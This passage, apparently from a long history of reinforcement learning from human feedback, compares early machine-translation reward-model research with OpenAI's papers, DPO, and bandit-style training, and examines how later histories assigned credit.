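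Translation researchers had also been building "quality estimation" models, which predict how good a translation is without a reference. Kreutzer and colleagues distinguish these from their own reward model. Quality estimation usually had more training data, its labels came from translators' corrections instead of ratings, and its main purpose was to predict how much editing a translation would need. In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues used their model's predictions directly as a reward for training a translation system. According to their paper, nobody had yet done this with quality estimation, though it was possible in principle.

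Ziegler and colleagues credit two papers by Jaques, from 2017 and 2019, for the KL penalty. In the 2017 paper, a program earned rewards for following rules of music theory, so the rewards didn't come from people. The 2019 paper was the chatbot study.

They also name Böhm's paper as concurrent work and say that it examined news summaries in more detail, while they were interested in learning from human feedback more generally and "at larger computational scale". They don't claim here to have been the first to train a text generator on human judgements.

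### The phrase and the acronym

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues trace modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which Akrour's and Cheng's groups introduced in 2011. They say the term RLHF came later as an alternative name and at first also meant learning from relative feedback, such as comparisons. For the new name, they cite a December 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI's March 2022 InstructGPT paper and the announcement of ChatGPT.

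The phrase is at least four years older than the earliest of these.

| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Knox and Stone | "Reinforcement learning from human reward" |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | "Reinforcement learning from human preferences" |
| 2017 | Nguyen and colleagues | "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" |
| May 2018 | Kreutzer and colleagues | "RL from human feedback" |
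| July 2019 | Riezler, for Heidelberg University | "RL from human feedback" |

Nguyen and colleagues put their paper online in July 2017, about six weeks after Christiano's. The abstract of their November version begins by calling translation a "natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback". They meant a user's quick rating of a single translation, so in its early years the phrase did not refer only to relative feedback.

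In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues used the phrase for a whole field, which they called "a growing area". They included Knox and Stone's ratings, Christiano's comparisons and the COACH algorithm, which has no reward model. By June 2021, half a year before Askell's paper, the full phrase was also in the title of a Heidelberg paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*.

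The phrase is made of ordinary words, and Knox and Stone's 2012 title differs from it only in the last word, so someone may well have used it before 2017. Nguyen's abstract is an early use, but it has not been shown to be the first.

The acronym is harder to date. The Heidelberg researchers shortened the phrase to "RL from human feedback", while the InstructGPT paper used "RLHF", so the acronym was in print by March 2022. Kaufmann's account is plausible if it refers only to the acronym, but it is wrong about the phrase and its original meaning.

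### What OpenAI's papers said about translation

OpenAI's researchers cited the translation work. In their introduction, Ziegler and colleagues write that researchers had only recently combined learned reward models with modern deep learning, and only in "relatively simple simulated environments". A few paragraphs later, they cite a 2018 paper by Kreutzer for "off-policy reward learning for translation". Kreutzer's paper is a counterexample to their earlier claim, since the Heidelberg reward models were neural networks and translation is not a simulated environment. They accurately describe Nguyen's paper as reinforcement learning on BLEU with error models that approximate human behaviour.

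A year later, Stiennon and colleagues mentioned translation only as one of six other areas in which human feedback had served as a reward, along with dialogue, semantic parsing, story generation, review generation and evidence extraction. One of the two papers they cited for translation, Bahdanau's, used BLEU as the reward and had no human feedback. Later in the same paragraph they cited it again, correctly, as an example of training on BLEU.

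In the same paragraph, Stiennon and colleagues say that their approach to reward modelling came from "learning to rank", the research on ordering search results by explicit ratings or clicks. Later histories seldom repeat this origin. The paper calls the work on agents in simulated environments, including Christiano's, "a related line of research", even though Christiano led the 2020 project.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

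InstructGPT applied the 2020 procedure to general requests, such as answering questions or drafting text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes its three steps:

1. Supervised training on about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, taught the model to answer questions and follow instructions.
2. A reward model learned from comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts.
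3. Reinforcement learning trained the policy against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts.

To train InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs for the Bradley-Terry formula, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

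InstructGPT also had a baseline that the 2020 study lacked, a supervised model trained on answers that labelers had written. The model that also learned from comparisons did better, but the two models didn't get the same amount of labelers' time, so the result still doesn't show whether writing answers or comparing them is a more efficient use of that time.

In its short history of RLHF, the InstructGPT paper says that researchers originally developed the technique for simple robots and Atari games and then applied it to summarization. It mentions translation separately, in a list of similar work in other areas that it cites as an influence.

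OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had trained the model with RLHF, "using the same methods as InstructGPT". For most people who learned the term after that, RLHF meant this procedure. According to Lambert's textbook, RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training in early 2023. Post-training is everything done to a language model after its initial training on web text. Many open projects doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary and tried to get similar behaviour from supervised training alone.

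### How later histories tell it

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the origins of RLHF from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh good and bad outcomes by their probability, through Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism to behavioural psychology and control theory. But when they review earlier RLHF research, they go directly from control problems to language models, and they call Ziegler's paper the initial work on RLHF for large language models.

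That claim is defensible if "language model" means a large general-purpose model such as GPT-2. It would be wrong about text generators in general, because by May 2018 the Heidelberg group had trained a reward model on human ratings of translations and used it to improve a neural translation system.

Lambert begins the history chapter of his textbook with TAMER and COACH. He places COACH "concurrently or soon after" TAMER, though the two are nine years apart. He then covers Christiano's work and the language-model papers of 2019 to 2022, but mentions no translation studies. He credits Ziegler's paper with formalising many of the standard terms, including learned reward models and KL distances.

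Lambert writes that his chapter is not comprehensive and concentrates on recent work leading to ChatGPT, and he refers readers who want a fuller list to a survey. The chapter is good evidence of which work he considers important to modern language models, but an omission is weak evidence that the missing work came later or didn't exist.

### Definitions that disagree

| Source | What it covers | Star ratings used directly as rewards |
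|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Improving a system from people's ratings | Included |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Learning from ratings or comparisons, with or without a reward model | Included |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, definition | Any human feedback that defines an agent's objective | Included |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, scope of the survey | Learning through a reward model | Left out |
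| Lambert and colleagues | A reward model from comparisons, followed by reinforcement learning | Left out |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, basic recipe | Supervised training, a reward model and reinforcement learning | Left out |

The first two rows describe how the papers used the phrase, as neither offers a formal definition.

Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF more broadly than most current usage does. Their definition includes comparisons, numerical scores, corrections, advice about actions, comments in ordinary language and implicit signals such as clicks. It therefore covers most of the Heidelberg work with human feedback, including the star ratings and search queries from eBay. They add that these terms have no universally agreed definitions and that the distinctions reflect their own reading of the literature.

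They contrast RLHF with two narrower terms. Preference-based reinforcement learning covers relative feedback such as comparisons and rankings. "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning", a term Christiano introduced in 2016 that never caught on, refers to training an agent that gets feedback on only some of its experiences. Early discussions of it concerned absolute scores, although Christiano is best known for learning from comparisons.

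The survey then covers much less than its definition allows. It concentrates on methods that meet four criteria:

- The agent learns its objective through a reward model.
- Human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective.
- People give the feedback interactively, while the agent is learning.
- The agent doesn't have to wait for people, and they don't have to be present all the time.

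Direct learning from ratings fails the first criterion. The successful Heidelberg reward model meets the first but fails the third, because the researchers collected all the judgements before training began. Most of its training data were also simulated ratings based on BLEU, which fits the second criterion poorly. The survey also focuses on control applications and on work after 2017, so much of the translation research falls outside its scope.

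Kaufmann and colleagues give good reasons to focus on reward models: researchers can train them with ordinary supervised learning and test them separately, and the agent can keep training on material nobody has judged. But they also say that for a long time almost nobody trained a policy directly on human feedback. That claim leaves out COACH, eBay's attempt to train on logged star ratings, and the Heidelberg parser that learned from nine users' judgements. If translation experiments with simulated ratings also count, direct training was the usual approach in translation until 2018.

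This survey states its limits clearly, but a reader who knows only the works it covers could easily conclude that RLHF has always required a reward model. Introductions for general readers now often define RLHF as including one.

### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published direct preference optimization (DPO). The method complicated the narrow definition of RLHF because it trains a policy on human comparisons without first training a separate reward model.

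The method starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which makes π(y|x) proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), where ρ is again the starting model. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] + c(x)

The last term, c(x), is the same for every output to a given input. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so c(x) cancels. The probability that people prefer output A to output B becomes

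P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log [π(A|x)/ρ(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x)/ρ(B|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This contains no reward model, only two policies whose probabilities a computer can calculate. DPO adjusts π to minimise −log P over the recorded choices.

The translations of "Das ist mir Wurst" show how this works. With β = 0.5 and rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the best policy changes the starting probabilities as follows:

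| Translation | Starting probability | Best policy | β log (π/ρ) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That is sausage to me | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.2 |
| That is not important for me | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| I don't care | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.9 |

The numbers in the fourth column are the rewards minus about 0.54. The gap between "I don't care" and the sausage sentence is 0.70 in both columns, so the formula predicts that a rater will prefer "I don't care" with probability 0.67. At the start of training, π equals ρ, so the fourth column is all zeros and every predicted preference is 0.5. Training adjusts the probabilities until the predictions match the raters' choices as well as possible. In this simple case, with enough comparisons, it would reach the same policy as reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model.

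Lambert's textbook says DPO had little visible effect at first. No influential model used it until autumn 2023, when researchers found it needed a lower learning rate. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two openly published models, then made it popular with groups that couldn't afford a complete reinforcement learning system.

Whether DPO is a form of RLHF depends on the definition. DPO learns from human feedback and aims at the same objective as RLHF, but it doesn't sample new outputs during training and has no separate reward model. The textbook uses the name in more than one way. It classifies RLHF and DPO as methods of "preference fine-tuning", but also describes DPO as optimising "the RLHF objective" and notes that people use RLHF for several overlapping approaches. It also calls rejection sampling the most basic RLHF technique. In that method, a reward model picks the best outputs and the generator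 then trains on them by ordinary supervised learning.

RLHF most commonly means training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, but not everybody accepts that definition. If DPO counts as RLHF because it learns from human preferences, the Heidelberg pairwise method of 2016 seems to count too, at least when people supply the preferences. That method also updated the generator directly from comparisons, though it had a different formula and used each comparison only once. The resemblance is not evidence that the Stanford researchers took the idea for DPO from it.

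### The bandit problem without its name

Although the name RLHF came to refer to work outside translation, the training procedure kept the form that translation researchers had given the problem. The InstructGPT paper describes its setting as a "bandit environment" in which the model receives a prompt and gives one response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. This is the three-step round from 2015, with a reward model scoring the response instead of the user.

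The 2020 summarization system worked the same way, though the paper doesn't use the word "bandit" for it. In a footnote, Stiennon and colleagues explain that the reward model scores only complete summaries and that later rewards are not discounted. Lambert's textbook presents this as the standard setup for language models. It lists three differences from ordinary reinforcement learning:

- A learned reward model replaces a fixed reward from the environment.
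- The response doesn't determine the next prompt, so there is no chain of states from one prompt to the next.
- One reward covers the complete response.

The book calls such rewards "bandit-style", and Kaufmann and colleagues give the bandit view of generative models its own section.

Most systems still treated each token as a separate action, because PPO came from games and robotics, where agents make long series of decisions. In the 2024 paper *Back to Basics*, Arash Ahmadian and colleagues argued that this was unnecessary for RLHF. They treated the whole response as one action and trained with variants of REINFORCE, which outperformed PPO in their experiments. They reasoned that a pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on sensible text, so the updates vary much less than they would for an agent starting from nothing. Kreutzer co-wrote the paper, which directly connects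 this return to simpler methods with the translation work.

One of their methods, REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples several responses to a prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline, so no second network has to predict the reward. If a generator samples each of the three translations of the idiom once, "I don't care" has a baseline of (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4 and a multiplier of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The middling translation gets 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05, and the sausage sentence gets 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.55.

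The same pattern spread to models trained to reason about mathematics and programming. Many of these use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. A response with thousands of tokens of reasoning may receive a single 1 or 0 at the end. According to Lambert's textbook, the method's name dates from the Tülu 3 project in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with GRPO, the same algorithm that BLEUBERI used with BLEU as the reward. Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a 2025 variant from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses the probability of the whole response, instead of individual tokens, to measure how far the policy has moved.

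Reasoning models don't need human judgements for this part of their training, so it isn't RLHF under any of the definitions above. A program that compares a final answer with a known solution has more in common with BLEU, which also needs a reference. The program is much more reliable than BLEU, though, because a mathematical answer can usually be marked right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1's last training stage combined such checks with reward models for general preferences.

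The idea of treating a whole text as one action with one score has survived. The shortage of information that originally defined bandit feedback has mostly gone, because a reward model or an answer checker can score several responses to the same prompt, which leave-one-out baselines require.

The one-action view also has limits. Some systems reward individual steps of reasoning, which assigns credit more precisely. An agent that searches the web or runs code receives new information between its actions, so its task is again a chain of decisions. According to the textbook, researchers can also model conversations with several turns this way.

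### Why the credit is uneven

Separate research communities are part of the explanation, but the two groups knew of each other's work. The Heidelberg researchers cited Christiano as well as Knox and Stone in 2018, and OpenAI's researchers cited Nguyen and Kreutzer in 2019. The documents show that each group sometimes misread the other.

In his 2019 article for Heidelberg University, Riezler wrote that earlier work, including Christiano's, used human knowledge to speed up learning, whereas in his own setting human feedback was the only reward available. This is unfair to Christiano's experiments, because the agents never received the game scores and the backflip task had no score to give them.

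*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* cites Christiano's 2017 paper as an example of learning from preferences in summarization, though that paper contained no summarization. It also says that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the preferences in Christiano's, Ziegler's or Stiennon's papers, but Ziegler's and Stiennon's had both reported how often labelers agreed. It could fairly have said that neither of those two published a comparison of the reliability of ratings and preferences.

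The continuity of OpenAI's team is easier to document. Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, three of the 2017 paper's six authors, also co-wrote Ziegler's paper, and Christiano and Amodei worked on Stiennon's. The later papers state which earlier method they follow. Nothing comparable connects a specific Heidelberg algorithm to InstructGPT. Work on games and robotics therefore has the stronger claim to be the source of OpenAI's method, even though the translation researchers had a reward model for text before OpenAI did.

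The two lines of research clearly differ in scale. The Heidelberg reward model learned from judgements of 800 translations, while OpenAI collected more than 60,000 human choices for each of its main summarization models. Ziegler and colleagues named scale as one of their aims. No source shows that scale in itself determined who got the credit, but it probably contributed to better results.

Results seem to be the most important factor in who is credited. The controlled translation study found only a small gain in BLEU, and the attempt at eBay failed. OpenAI reported that people preferred its summaries to those written by the original authors, and it later released a product that millions of people used. Lambert chose the papers in his textbook's influential history chapter for their part in leading to ChatGPT, so the connection is documented for at least one history.
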